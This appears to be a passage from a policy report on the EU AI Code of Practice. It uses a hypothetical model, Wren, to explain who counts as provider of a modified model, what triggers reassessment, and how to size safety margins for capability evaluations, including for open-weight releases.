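The test also leaves a gap for models just below the threshold. Suppose another company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train Wren further. The total is then 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the added compute is less than a third of Wren's original compute. By the Commission's indicator, the company isn't the provider of the modified model, and Wren's developer didn't do the extra training, so it is unclear who should notify the Commission. The Commission could still decide that the company had changed the model significantly,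 since the one-third figure is only indicative.

Customers can also fine-tune a model through its developer's service without receiving the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification, so the developer might have to count the fine-tuning compute towards the model's total.

### What triggers a new test

The *Code of Practice* requires developers of models with systemic risk to run quick tests at trigger points they choose in advance. These might depend on time, training compute, run-time compute or access to new tools. A developer must carry out a full reassessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include:

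- a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation at run time
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- better evaluation methods, or other developments that make the old results unreliable.

A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. Its original report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. Wren's developer might write, for example, that its finding on biology lapses if anyone gets Wren to score above 50 on the laboratory test. This gives the AI Office a specific condition to check later.

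A developer doesn't have to make the six-monthly update to a report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have stayed the same. It might wrongly rely on this exception because it hasn't changed the weights, even though outsiders have found ways to elicit more capability from the model. Data on actual use could reveal this added capability. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), a German trade-press article, the AI Office told the Code's signatories in July 2026 that such data can feed into their risk assessments.

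The *Code of Practice* is more lenient about comparisons between models. If Wren relies on Heron's assessment and Heron stops being a safe reference model, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of Wren's assessment that it skipped. Six months seems reasonable if Heron lost its status because of a gap in its paperwork. It is too long if testers discovered that Heron had a dangerous ability, because Wren may well have it too.

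Company policies have used similar triggers, such as the fourfold increase in effective compute in Anthropic's 2025 policy and METR's template. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a single typical improvement can be worth more than a fourfold increase on the tasks it helps with. A developer may not know when outsiders have made such improvements, so a regular retest, such as METR's every six months, is an important backup.

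Under one policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company "may" test more often or change its alert threshold if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is too small, but it is not required to. The reviewers gave the company 25% for how it accounted for improvements after training, and wanted more detail on which improvements it had considered and how it had forecast them.

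### Choosing a safety margin

The margin has to last until the developer can act on the next test. A finding remains sound for t months if

s + g + r · t < T

where s, g and T are, as before, the measured score, what attackers could add today and the dangerous score. The new term, r, is the number of points that better tools and methods are likely to add each month.

Suppose Wren scores 41 on the laboratory test, where 55 is dangerous. Its evaluators add 6 points for improvements attackers could make today and expect later improvements to add one point a month. The finding then stays valid for just under eight months. If the developer retests every six months and needs another month to analyse the results and respond, the highest plausible score by then is 54, just below the threshold. If improvements add 1.5 points a month, the finding stays valid for only a little over five months, and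 the developer has to retest every four months.

Estimating r is the hard part. A developer could keep an old model unchanged, test it every few months with the best tools and scaffolding then available, and record how much its score rises. Davidson and colleagues recommend research on how these gains grow over time, partly to help developers set their margins. Since one new method can add several points at once, a developer should use a high estimate of r instead of the average.

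Developers can also build in a margin by making a test easier to pass. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

The *Code of Practice* requires the margin to account for later improvements and possible weak elicitation, but gives no figure for it. It also suggests considering how accurate similar past assessments were. A developer that has underestimated three models in a row should therefore leave a wider margin for the fourth.

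### Why published weights need a larger margin

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need a smaller margin if they monitor how people use a model and can intervene, for example by restricting its features. A developer that has published the weights can't do this, even if a later test shows that the model has become dangerous.

The margin for an open model therefore has to last as long as people are likely to use the model. If that is three years and improvements add one point a month, Wren would need to score below 13 on the laboratory test, instead of the 41 that was acceptable with a retest every six months.

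Looking for improvements to a model can also cost much less than training one, so many more people can do it. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and found that fine-tuning sometimes takes less than 0.01% of the original training compute. For a model like GPT-4, that would cost less than $5,000.

One objection is that such a large margin would rule out almost any useful open model. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes scores keep rising at the same rate for three years, whereas gains from any one method tend to level off. Attackers may also have switched to a stronger open model by then. That would limit the harm from a mistaken finding about Wren, but the finding would still be wrong.

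A developer can reduce the guesswork by trying some of the attackers' methods before release, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and cyberattacks. The measured score then includes the gains the developer finds, so the margin only has to cover gains it missed and those from methods others will invent later.
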